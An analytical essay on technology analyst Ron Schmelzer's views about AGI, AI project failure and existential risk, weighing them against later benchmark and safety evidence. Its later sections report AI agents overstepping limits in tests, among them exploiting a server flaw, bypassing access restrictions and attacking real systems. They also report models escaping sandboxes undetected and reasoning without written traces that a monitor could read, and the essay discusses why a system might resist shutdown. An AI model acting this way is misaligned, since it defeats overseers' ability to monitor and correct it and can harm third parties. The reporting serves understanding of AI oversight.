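# Ron Schmelzer on Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk from AI

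## Who Ron Schmelzer is and where his views are recorded

Ron Schmelzer is a technology analyst and entrepreneur in Maryland who advises organisations on how to use artificial intelligence (AI). He and Kathleen Walch founded the AI research and training firm Cognilytica in 2017 and hosted *AI Today*, a podcast about how businesses and governments adopt AI. He has also written about AI for Forbes and the trade publisher TechTarget. He has commented on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, and on the fear that AI might escape human control. He approaches these questions from the perspective of organisations trying to make AI projects work, and does not have a background in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

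### From ZapThink to the Project Management Institute

Schmelzer has a computer science degree from MIT and an MBA from Johns Hopkins. According to his Cognitive World biography, *Ron Schmelzer*, he started two software ventures in the mid-1990s and then ChannelWave, an enterprise software company that raised more than $60 million before Click Commerce bought it.

His next company, ZapThink, matters more here. It was an analyst firm that studied service-oriented architecture, a way of building business software out of separate services that call one another over a network, and advised the people who buy it. Schmelzer wrote a book on the subject with Jason Bloomberg, *Service-Orient or Be Doomed* (2006), whose title is typical of how analysts sell a trend. ZapThink also sold training. The IT History Society describes a certification course, the Licensed ZapThink Architect, as the firm's flagship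 offering and says that more than 1,500 people were certified. Dovèl Technologies bought ZapThink in August 2011. Neither company disclosed the terms, according to Washington Technology's *Dovèl Technologies acquires SOA, cloud computing training firm* (2011).

Cognilytica also combined analysis with certification, this time for AI. Its main product is Cognitive Project Management for AI (CPMAI), a method for running AI projects, with a course and a credential. Schmelzer told the host Galen Low in The Digital Project Manager's *How a Shared AI Mindset Can Drive Real Organizational Transformation* that CPMAI began when a large government organisation and a large bank each asked for an approach that would let them rely on AI for work that people used to do. He said ordinary software methods did not fit because the data determines what an AI system does and the programmer cannot simply specify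 it. He and Walch therefore adapted CRISP-DM, an older method for data-mining projects. CPMAI has six phases, and a team starts by asking what problem it wants to solve and whether the problem needs AI at all, then what data it has and may use. Buying tools comes fourth. Schmelzer compared the AI in such a project to an intern who started a week ago, because the team depends on the intern and cannot fire them, but cannot delegate everything to them.

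The Project Management Institute (PMI), the professional body for project managers, acquired Cognilytica. PMI announced the purchase on 19 September 2024 in *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession* (2024) and said that both founders would join its staff. Cognilytica said in its podcast episode on the sale that the two had joined PMI's senior leadership team.

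It is unclear whether he still works at PMI in December 2026. When he spoke to Low, he was Global Head of AI Partnerships and Outreach at PMI and general manager of PMI Cognilytica. Audible's listing of that episode (2025) dates it to 22 April 2025. The Org's profile, *Ron Schmelzer*, gives the same titles, but it is undated and so is weak evidence of his current job. He no longer co-hosts the podcast. In the episode list at Podurama's *AI Today Podcast*, Walch and Schmelzer host together on 9 July 2025 and Walch hosts alone from 16 July. PMI now presents her as the only host on its own page for the show, *AI Today Podcast*.

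### The terms

Most of the disagreement about AGI and its dangers turns on a few words that people use loosely.

Narrow AI performs a particular task or a limited range of tasks. Schmelzer gave Low the example of software that examines medical images for a possible aneurysm. It may be excellent at that and useless at anything else. AGI, by contrast, would be a single system that could, for example, keep a firm's books, teach a chemistry class and plan an office move, each as well as a competent person in the job, without anyone rebuilding it between tasks. Older writing and some episodes of *AI Today* use "weak AI" for narrow AI and "strong AI" for AGI.

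*What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer by Bergmann and Downie (2024), defines AGI as AI that would match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". KMWorld's *Will AGI be intelligent?* quotes a looser definition from Wikipedia that requires only "a wide range of cognitive tasks". A system that writes good software and legal briefs but can't keep track of a month-long project might meet only the looser definition. A sensible middle definition is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

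Some researchers have tried to measure general intelligence instead of arguing over how to define it. Fortune (2026) reported that a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, following a well-tested psychological model of human abilities, and scored AI models on them. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 57%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the score is no guide to the models of December 2026. People have not agreed on a test for AGI, but the work shows that "how close is AGI?" can have a numerical answer once they do.

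Superintelligence goes further and means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task. A system would qualify if it outdid every pharmaceutical laboratory at finding drugs, every general at strategy and every programmer at writing code. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) introduced a conversation with Malo Bourgon by raising both the appeal of superintelligence, in faster medicine and science, and the power it would concentrate in whoever controlled it.

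An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A standard example is an engineered plague that leaves no survivors. Even a severe financial crash does not qualify, because people recover from crashes.

Loss of control and misuse are two ways AI could do harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's intentions in ways people cannot correct. If an AI agent running a company's servers copied itself elsewhere to avoid being switched off, and nobody could find the copies, its owners would have lost control of it. Misuse means that an AI does something bad because its user wants it to, as when a fraudster clones a director's voice to order a bank transfer. Neither example is an existential catastrophe, but either route could lead to one if the system were powerful enough. A person can worry about one route and dismiss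 the other.

### Two disputes that people run together

One dispute is over whether AGI is near. In March 2025 Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, reported that leaders of the big AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, said it was, while many researchers considered such claims marketing. A week later Science Friday's *What Artificial General Intelligence Could Mean For Our Future* (2025) reported that the timetable depends on whom one asks and how they define AGI. The definition matters because two people can agree on everything that current models can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI is two years off or twenty, if one has the "wide range" test in mind and the other has "any task". People who share a definition also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Both reports date from spring 2025,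 which is a long time ago in this field.

The other dispute is whether advanced AI could escape control, with disastrous results. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that keeping a superintelligence safe would require a safety system that never fails, however capable the AI becomes and whoever tries to abuse it or hacks it. Complex software is not that reliable, and he sees no chance of achieving such reliability for something smarter than all of humanity combined. He concludes that a pause in development is not enough and that nobody should ever build general superintelligence.

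That argument depends heavily on the word "once". Every large software system fails occasionally, and engineers accept this because they can usually notice the failure and repair it. Someone who expects the same of superintelligence can accept everything Yampolskiy says about software and still reject the ban. His case also needs the premise that a superintelligent system could prevent people from repairing its first serious failure. Other worried people are less certain. When Clearer Thinking asked the physicist Anthony Aguirre whether safe superintelligent AI is possible, he answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not". The question is also discussed well beyond specialist circles. For Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), the hosts brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton.

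Settling one of these disputes does not settle the other. Yampolskiy's claim begins with "if we build" and gives no date, so a person who expects superintelligence in 2090 can accept it entirely. Someone who expects AGI next year can also trust engineers to control it. Timing does affect priority, because a danger seventy years away leaves more room to work on other things first. If Schmelzer complains about AI hype or calls superintelligence distant, that alone does not show whether he thinks it would be safe or controllable. Readers need a separate statement from him on that question.

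### What the record can prove

Those statements are scattered, and they differ a good deal in what they can prove.

The best evidence of Schmelzer's views comes from him speaking at length without a co-host, as he did in his interview with Low, where he ranks some dangers of AI against others. The transcript needs care because software produced it and it is full of slips ("Gentech AI" is presumably "agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision). The two speakers also agree most of the time, so a hasty reader could easily credit Schmelzer with something Low said. For example, Low brings up the *Terminator* films and suggests that AI is not the super-villain of the story right now, which Schmelzer never says. When The Digital Project Manager turned Schmelzer's remark on superintelligence into a display quotation, it left out an "I think" that is in the transcript,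 which makes him sound a little surer than he was.

*AI Today* is far larger but much less informative per episode. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Today Podcast* lists 520 episodes, most with a description that breaks off after a few sentences. A description shows that the hosts took up a topic, but it only sometimes includes a claim and rarely gives the reasons for it. For instance, the entry for a 2023 episode on the risks of generative AI breaks off after the question of what happens when people rely too much on technology, before any answer. Three episodes on trustworthy AI, the firm's heading for ethics, transparency and governance, open with nearly identical sentences about AI's potential for great value and great harm, which should count as one piece of evidence rather than three. Similarly, the definition of AGI in the glossary episode should not be read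 as a forecast.

A few of the episode descriptions for Cognilytica's *AI Today Podcast* are fuller. Those on the firm's "AI-Enabled Vision of the Future" include predictions, such as that privacy will go from an expectation to a luxury once AI is in everything. But the "we" in them is Walch and Schmelzer together, so they show that he put his name to these claims, not that he originated them or would have phrased them that way. In interview episodes, the opinions may belong to neither host. Walch's later solo episodes are not evidence of Schmelzer's views. This matters because, according to the listing at radio.dk, she returned in 2026 to one of the show's earliest questions, "Should we be afraid of AI?"

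The biographies in PMI's *How to Avoid AI Project Failure* describe both Schmelzer and Walch as regular Forbes contributors and TechTarget columnists. Because they worked at the same firm on the same subjects, readers can identify a Forbes article's author only by its byline, not by its topic or a mention of Cognilytica. Other writers' summaries of Schmelzer, such as a newspaper column's summary of his 2019 Forbes essay on the fear of AI, are decent evidence of his main points but poor evidence of his wording, his caveats or what he left out.

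### What Cognilytica sells

Cognilytica's business is training people to run AI projects, and it uses the podcast to help find customers. The notes to many episodes link to a free introductory CPMAI course and to the paid certification. Some episodes come close to being advertisements. In one, according to the notes, a certified consultant discusses whether the certification is worth it. Schmelzer is open about his stake. He told Low that, from his "selfish" perspective, everybody should take the course, and that the price had fallen from between $2,800 and $3,800 to $699 since PMI took it over. PMI (2026) announced in June that US federal agencies could buy the certification more quickly through a Department of War marketplace.

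A business like this does best when customers believe that AI is useful, already here, and hard enough to get right that they need a method. PMI's *Preparing Project Managers for an AI-Driven Future* (2024) attributed a similar message to the two founders, that AI is already reshaping jobs and project managers are well placed to benefit. Deflating hype also suits the business, because a high failure rate for AI projects is a reason to buy training. The view that nobody should ever build superintelligence gives project managers nothing to apply in their work. Someone in Schmelzer's position would probably talk a lot about data, governance and failed projects and little about extinction, whatever he privately thought of the odds.

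So his emphasis is weak evidence of how he ranks the risks, and his silence on a subject is even weaker evidence. His commercial interest also doesn't settle whether he is right, because whether AI projects fail for lack of good data depends on the facts about those projects, whoever profits from the argument. Commercial motives can also lead people to promote AGI. The researchers in Barfield's article suspected company leaders of this, but their suspicion does not show that AGI is far off. Schmelzer's sales motive did not keep the larger fears out of his work altogether. He told Low that superintelligence had been among the fears covered in the CPMAI training "for a long time".

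## What he says about AGI and AI hype

### AGI in the glossary

Schmelzer and Walch defined AGI on *AI Today* in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in a glossary for beginners. On 4 November, in the *AI Glossary Series* (2022), they pointed out that the term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1956 and still has no commonly accepted definition, then gave Cognilytica's own. A week later they presented AGI as a goal that listeners can understand only by contrast with narrow AI, and explained why the older names, "strong AI" and "weak AI", had fallen out of favour.

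Whatever reasons they gave, there are good reasons to object to the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI". The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, so the phrase mixes up what a system can do with whether it thinks. "Weak" is also an odd word for a chess program that beats every human player.

On the 18 November episode of AI Today, the hosts went further and suggested that arguing over what counts as AI often doesn't help. They preferred the term "cognitive technology" for machines that mimic or approach human intelligence. Around 2018 or 2019, Cognilytica had already stopped asking whether a product was AI and started asking what the customer wanted it to do, Walch explained on Pondering AI, a podcast hosted by Kimberly Nevala of the software company SAS. The firm sorted the answers into seven "patterns",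 including conversation, recognition, prediction and autonomous operation.

This is sensible for someone choosing a project. A bank that wants to catch fraud needs software that spots outliers, and gains nothing from debating the nature of intelligence. But a list of uses doesn't show how general a system is. Walch put large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, under conversation, and the same models can now also recognise images, operate a computer and write software. A single system that covers most of the seven patterns is what people who talk about AGI have in mind, but the scheme would list it under several headings with no sign that it was unusual.

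### No date for AGI

None of Schmelzer's dated statements on AI's future gives a year for AGI. In August 2021 he and Walch were guests on *AI Today, Tomorrow, & Forever*, a podcast episode from the research organisation CNA. Its topics included business trends and "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm for the field and investment in it decline. On 1 September 2021 they talked to the journalist Craig S. Smith on Eye on A.I. (2021) about what it would take to reach human-level AGI. That topic implies that something was still missing in 2021, which few people would have disputed, but not how long it would take to find.

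In the Pondering AI interview, which Chartable dates to 20 November 2024, Schmelzer said that members of PMI's local chapters kept asking how AI would affect them in the next five to ten years, and that he thought they would be lucky to have "5 to 10 months". He was talking about people's jobs, though out of context the remark could be mistaken for a forecast of imminent AGI. He also described a "hyper accelerated timeline" and said that a new model might appear within six months and do something amazing that nobody could do before.

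The record from 2025 and 2026 doesn't include a predicted date for AGI from him either. In April 2025 he talked to Low about superintelligence, a step beyond AGI. His TechTarget biography now describes him as the founder of Scalebrate, which helps very small businesses grow with AI and automation. The article listed there for 30 September 2026 is about uses of big data.

It would be wrong to call Schmelzer an AGI sceptic on this evidence. He told project managers to expect disruption within months, which suggests he doesn't think AI is mostly hype.

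### Why AI projects fail

His complaint about hype concerns what happens after an organisation decides to use AI. In an episode of 10 July 2024, listed by My Podcast Data, he and Walch argued that the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" does not work for AI projects, because 70% to 80% of them already fail to meet their objectives. Two days later they said that small problems cause AI projects to fail more often than big ones, and that nobody can set up an AI system and forget about it.

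Schmelzer gave his reasoning for this on Pondering AI, where he said that good people with good technology can still get a bad result because so much depends on the data, a point he also made to Low. His example was a system for reading radiology images, built by a team under the well-known AI researcher Andrew Ng. It worked very well at Stanford Hospital but failed badly at an older hospital down the street, which had an older machine and slightly different procedures. Schmelzer concluded that the team needed a better process that would have made them ask early on what data the system would encounter in use. He also listed more ordinary causes of failure, such as solving the wrong problem or using AI where something simpler would do.

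The failure rate is less well supported. The July 2024 description gives no source for it, and Schmelzer gave none when he told Nevala that, "as you know", 80% of AI projects fail. The two versions also differ in meaning. A project that aims to cut costs by 20% and cuts them by 12% has missed its objective, but most managers would not say it failed.

Similar numbers had circulated for years. In 2018 the research firm Gartner predicted that 85% of AI projects through 2022 would deliver erroneous outcomes. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), by James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry of the research organisation RAND, came out a month after the podcast episode and repeated a figure of more than 80%, attributed only to "some estimates". Most AI projects of that period plausibly disappointed somebody, but the precise figure deserves little weight,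 especially when it comes from a firm that sold training as the remedy.

MIT's Project NANDA later reported an even worse figure than Schmelzer's in *The GenAI Divide* (2025), with 95% of organisations getting no return from their investments in generative AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NANDA's covers only one kind of AI and measures financial return, which is a harder test than whether a system works. That October, Fortune (2025) described company projects stuck in "pilot purgatory" and buyers questioning what they got for their money.

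### What failed projects can prove

The MIT report contains a good reason not to conclude from the failure of most AI projects that AI is less capable than people claim. Employees at more than 90% of the companies it surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only about 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The official projects were failing while staff found the same sort of technology useful enough to bring in themselves. Schmelzer had noticed something similar in 2024. He told Nevala that workers dislike it when an employer automates their whole job category but are happy to automate two hours of their own eight-hour day.

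RAND researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Most of the causes they found were organisational: leaders who misunderstand the problem, missing data, a fascination with the newest tools, and poor infrastructure. A better model would not fix a misunderstanding about what the business needs. But the remaining cause was AI's limited capability, as some problems were too hard for it at the time.

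The radiology story also supports a different lesson from the one Schmelzer drew. A human radiologist could move to the older hospital down the street and keep working, but the software failed to generalise, and generality is what separates AGI from narrow AI. So the failure was partly about process and partly about the limits of that system. It is not evidence about the limits of later systems, which have different designs and far more training data.

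Overall, then, the failure rate supports Schmelzer's advice about running projects, and it barely bears on how near AGI is.

### Patterns without understanding

Schmelzer made one claim about AI capability that later evidence can test. On 3 July 2024, according to My Podcast Data, he and Walch discussed the "DIKUW pyramid", a diagram that rises from data through information, knowledge and understanding to wisdom. That November, he told Nevala that information comes from connecting pieces of data, and knowledge from finding patterns in those connections, which is what machine learning does. He said machines stop there because they can "sense the patterns" without understanding them, and that they probably would not be good at critical thinking and common-sense reasoning "for a while".

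His example was arithmetic. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Schmelzer said that such a model treats 3 and 5 as words instead of numbers, so asking it to do a sum is like looking up the answer in a very big dictionary that probably doesn't contain it. He also said that one of OpenAI's models miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" as two. He acknowledged that o1, a newer OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, was supposed to have fixed this, and he took that as a clue that machines needed an extra level.

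The dictionary comparison no longer fits how models perform. If models only looked up answers, they would fail on problems whose solutions nobody had published. FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and its fourth tier is at research level. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on that tier, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

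He may not have had mathematics in mind when he spoke of common sense. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, is a better test of that. It puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar, game-like environment with no instructions in words. The agent has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves, and plan its actions. Repeating familiar patterns should not help it much. Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, and on 96% of the levels it used fewer actions than ARC Prize's median human baseline.

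The two scores differ because of the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's standard setup treats every company's model alike. The other setup uses an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, so Astra can build on what it has already worked out. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one is probably a better guide to what Astra can do in a product that preserves its reasoning.

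If no performance would count against the claim that Astra doesn't really understand anything, it is a claim about the inner nature of machines, and project managers can't use it to predict what AI will fail at. As a prediction about performance, Schmelzer's "for a while" held for less than two years for much of what most people would call reasoning. His caution has held up better for critical thinking about open-ended questions, which is harder to score.

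### Has AGI arrived?

Many researchers shared this kind of doubt in early 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield reported the same month that many researchers saw the companies' AGI claims as marketing. But the survey question was about how AGI might be reached, not when it would arrive, so a respondent could expect AGI by 2027 through some new idea and still answer "very unlikely". Later progress doesn't strictly refute the majority, because people can argue over whether training models to reason at length counts as scaling up or as something new.

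The public argument about AGI did not become any clearer in 2026. In April, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) contrasted the company's estimate with a prominent cognitive scientist's view that AGI was nowhere close. A percentage like that means little unless people agree on what counts as AGI. In September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society, a research society, pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed.

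If AGI only has to match people across "a wide range of cognitive tasks", Astra qualifies fairly comfortably. It does research-level mathematics, learns unfamiliar games and scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Brockman's view is easy to defend under this definition.

If AGI instead means the ability to learn new skills efficiently, which ARC Prize says it wants to measure, then the 99.9% is strong evidence and the 62.7% is respectable. But ARC Prize warns that a near-perfect score on its benchmark does not prove AGI, because the games are only a sample of the new things a person might have to learn.

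"Nearly all cognitive tasks" is a harder standard, and I think the case that Astra meets it is unproven. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. These low scores count against it only if competent people do better on the same tasks, since a test can be hard for everyone. On the strictest definition, "any task", a single ordinary mental job that people do better would disqualify Astra, and no finite list of successes could prove that it qualifies.

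Other proposals differ in what they test as well as in how high they set the standard. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, which a language model without a robot body can't attempt. Nils Nilsson's employment test is whether AI can do the jobs that people do for pay. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed, with success on at least eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Nobody has run Astra directly on some of the proposed tests, so whether it meets those definitions is unknown.

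It also matters which system people are judging. Around the time of these claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra then helped formalise and verify it. That work better supports the claim that OpenAI has AGI, or is close to it, than the claim that Astra is AGI.

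All these verdicts concern the same model with the same scores, which makes Cognilytica's old complaint about definitions look reasonable. But we can still learn a lot from the scores, and they would be just as surprising without the word "AGI" to someone who had expected slow progress.

### Fast models and slow organisations

Schmelzer's point about badly run projects still holds despite these results, because an organisation still has to put a capable model to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the best version of that point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, and argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits that spread.

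They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around electricity. A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is in a similar position to those early factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits Schmelzer's advice about data and process better than it fits his "5 to 10 months". He might reply that individuals change their habits in months while their employers take years, which would fit what he told Nevala about people automating their own work. The argument is weakest for AI companies. If AI speeds up AI research, a few laboratories that adopt their own tools unusually quickly could keep improving their models while most organisations are still running pilots. Schmelzer's evidence comes mainly from banks, government agencies and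 other ordinary users of AI, so it is a poor guide to how fast those laboratories will move.

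## His case against fearing AI, and the harms he stresses

In 2019 Schmelzer wrote a Forbes essay on why people fear AI. Everything below about the essay relies on Herman M. Lagon's summary in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, published in the Daily Guardian, a Philippine newspaper. Lagon added a good deal of his own material. Some of it is easy to spot because it postdates Schmelzer's essay: the stories about ChatGPT, a 2023 McKinsey estimate of how many work hours AI could take over, the fake videos of politicians, and 2025 essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

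### Four fears

The first fear, which Hollywood encourages, is that people will lose control of their machines. Schmelzer answers that machines can be intelligent without rebelling. The second is that AI will take people's jobs, and he answers that technology usually changes employment and rarely eliminates it outright. The third is that bad people will misuse AI. He doesn't try to allay this fear, and he thinks rogue individuals are a graver risk than states because nothing restrains them from turning the technology into a weapon. The fourth is that superintelligent machines will outgrow people and stop caring about them.

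Lagon gives no answer from Schmelzer to the fourth fear. He writes that the AI experts Li Deng and Gary Bradski call it premature, but it is unclear whether he took that from the essay or from elsewhere. Even if Schmelzer did cite them, calling the fear premature is a claim about timing, not about whether superintelligence would be safe.

So the essay, as Lagon conveys it, argues against fearing the machines and in favour of fearing some of the people who use them.

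### Panic and adaptation

Schmelzer's general argument is historical. Panic has always followed progress, he says, and the fear that AI might outthink us is today's version of older fears about the printing press, the steam engine and the internet. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. New technologies have repeatedly caused alarm.
2. People adapted to them.
3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
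4. So people will adapt to AI too, and this alarm will pass.

The alarms are easy to document, and people did adapt, but often by acting on the alarm. Steam boilers killed many people in the nineteenth century, until engineers and governments brought in design standards and inspections. If the public had dismissed fear of the explosions as the usual panic about progress, these measures would have come later. The argument also has a selection problem, since only a species that has survived all its inventions can look back over them. Lagon's own summary of the argument ends with the words "so far".

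The weakest step is the claim that AI is the same kind of thing as a steam engine. A steam engine has no goal, whereas an AI agent with a goal looks for steps that lead to it, including steps its makers never thought of. The philosopher Émile P. Torres raised another difference in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), while replying to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, who expected AI to improve gradually like most technologies. Torres pointed out that AI, unlike cars, can design its own successors, and the improvements could compound. This was mostly speculation in 2017, but by December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, stated as fact in its *Technical primer* (2026) that people use AI systems to speed up AI research.

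A defender of Schmelzer could reply that some older tools pursued goals too. A heat-seeking missile steers towards its target and a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, yet neither has ever got out of hand in the way people fear from AI. So having a goal isn't enough to set AI apart from older tools. The important difference is how many means a system can use. A thermostat can switch the heating on or off, while an agent that can write code, browse the internet and work with other agents has far more options, which its makers can't list in advance.

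Schmelzer's comparison of AI with earlier tools was more reasonable in 2019, when businesses mostly used AI to sort images, score customers or predict demand, than it is now. History still gives a decent reason to expect that schools will cope with AI-written essays, but it is a much weaker guide to systems that choose their own means.

### Intelligence without rebellion

Schmelzer is right that an intelligent machine need not rebel, and people who worry about superintelligence generally agree with him. Shermer made a similar point by quoting the psychologist Steven Pinker: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." There is no good reason to believe that a clever enough machine will come to resent its masters, as happens in films about robot uprisings.

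Torres replied that the danger never depended on resentment. A bulldozer with its throttle wedged down by a shoe will wreck part of a city without feeling anything. Builders who put up a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they are much more powerful than ants and want something else. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals might treat people the same way, and it wouldn't need emotions or consciousness to do so.

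If intelligence is separate from goals, as Pinker argues, a very capable system's goals need not include gaining power, but they need not include people's welfare either. Such a system might also resist correction without anything like a will to rebel. Almost any goal gives it some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

Torres's argument has weak points too. Torres claims that human values are so fragile that getting them 90% right may be useless, just as dialling nine out of ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you want. But many things don't work like phone numbers. A recipe that is 90% right, for example, usually still makes an edible meal. Torres also worried that a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible would ignore everything the passenger had left unsaid, such as not running anyone over.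 Current language models are rather good at inferring what people leave unsaid. When they go wrong, it is often because they carry on past a limit they appear to have understood.

### The accountability condition

Schmelzer's reassurance is conditional. As Lagon presents his point, machines can magnify human purpose "if ethics and accountability remain in the human loop", though the wording may be Lagon's. This condition is more useful than the slogan about rebellion because people can check whether it is met. They have to be able to find out what an AI system did to hold anyone accountable for it, and to stop it in time to prevent harm.

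On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where its Claude models did things nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. US government agencies ran some of the websites, and Anthropic notified those agencies and briefed the White House.

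Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic later edited one transcript from those incidents to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real. The model attacked anyway, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. But the models never strayed from the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and made no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, so their behavior was closer to Torres's bulldozer than to an uprising.

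Similarly, AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

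These responses partly support Schmelzer. People found out what the agents had done, took responsibility and changed the controls, but only after the agents had acted. Both organisations also employ specialists to look for this behaviour, so an ordinary company that gives an agent access to its systems would probably notice less. Anthropic could also report only the cases it had found.

Whether people will keep noticing depends on monitorability, AISI's term for how well they can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is typically another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, found that several of the properties monitorability relies on are weakening. The paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*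 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was on problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning can't detect reasoning the agent never wrote down. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words.

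In another test, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

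None of this establishes an existential risk. The models in the sandbox test were following instructions to escape, and AISI has no figures on how often models hide things in ordinary use. To cause an existential catastrophe, a system would have to keep pursuing a harmful goal, evade or overpower everyone who tried to stop it, and do damage that humanity could never recover from. The AISI results are relevant to evasion. The Anthropic cases show models overstepping limits during narrow tasks, which is weak evidence about lasting harmful goals. Neither provides much evidence on whether any system could do that much damage.

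They do show that accountability can't be taken for granted. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Winter (2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines it. Schmelzer's reassurance depends on a condition that is getting harder to meet.

### Bias, black boxes and malicious AI

On *AI Today*, Schmelzer stresses more familiar harms. Between August and October 2023, he and Walch devoted seven episodes to trustworthy AI, covering ethics, responsibility, transparency, governance and explainability. In the first, according to My Podcast Data, they argued that people almost never regain trust in an AI system once they lose it, and that trustworthy AI takes more than a policy statement or a press release. Their glossary episodes that autumn also covered several related terms.

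One of the terms was algorithmic discrimination, which happens when bias in the training data leads to unfair decisions. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on thirty years of decisions by loan officers who distrusted applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The model will probably rate those applicants as worse risks too. If it is also a "black box", meaning people can't follow how it reaches its results, the bank can't tell a rejected applicant what went wrong. And if the bank has weak governance, nobody there has the job of checking. The three problems make each other worse, and none of them requires advanced AI, since a crude scoring model from 2015 could cause them all.

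On 20 November 2023 the hosts discussed malicious AI, deepfakes and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. According to My Podcast Data, they warned that malicious AI was on the rise and that it had become hard to believe anything people read, hear or see. This fits the essay of four years earlier, in which Schmelzer took misuse more seriously than any other fear about AI.

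### Rogue individuals and states

A year of AI-assisted hacking offers a test of that fear. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post on attacks by AI agents. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combine software that security teams built to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

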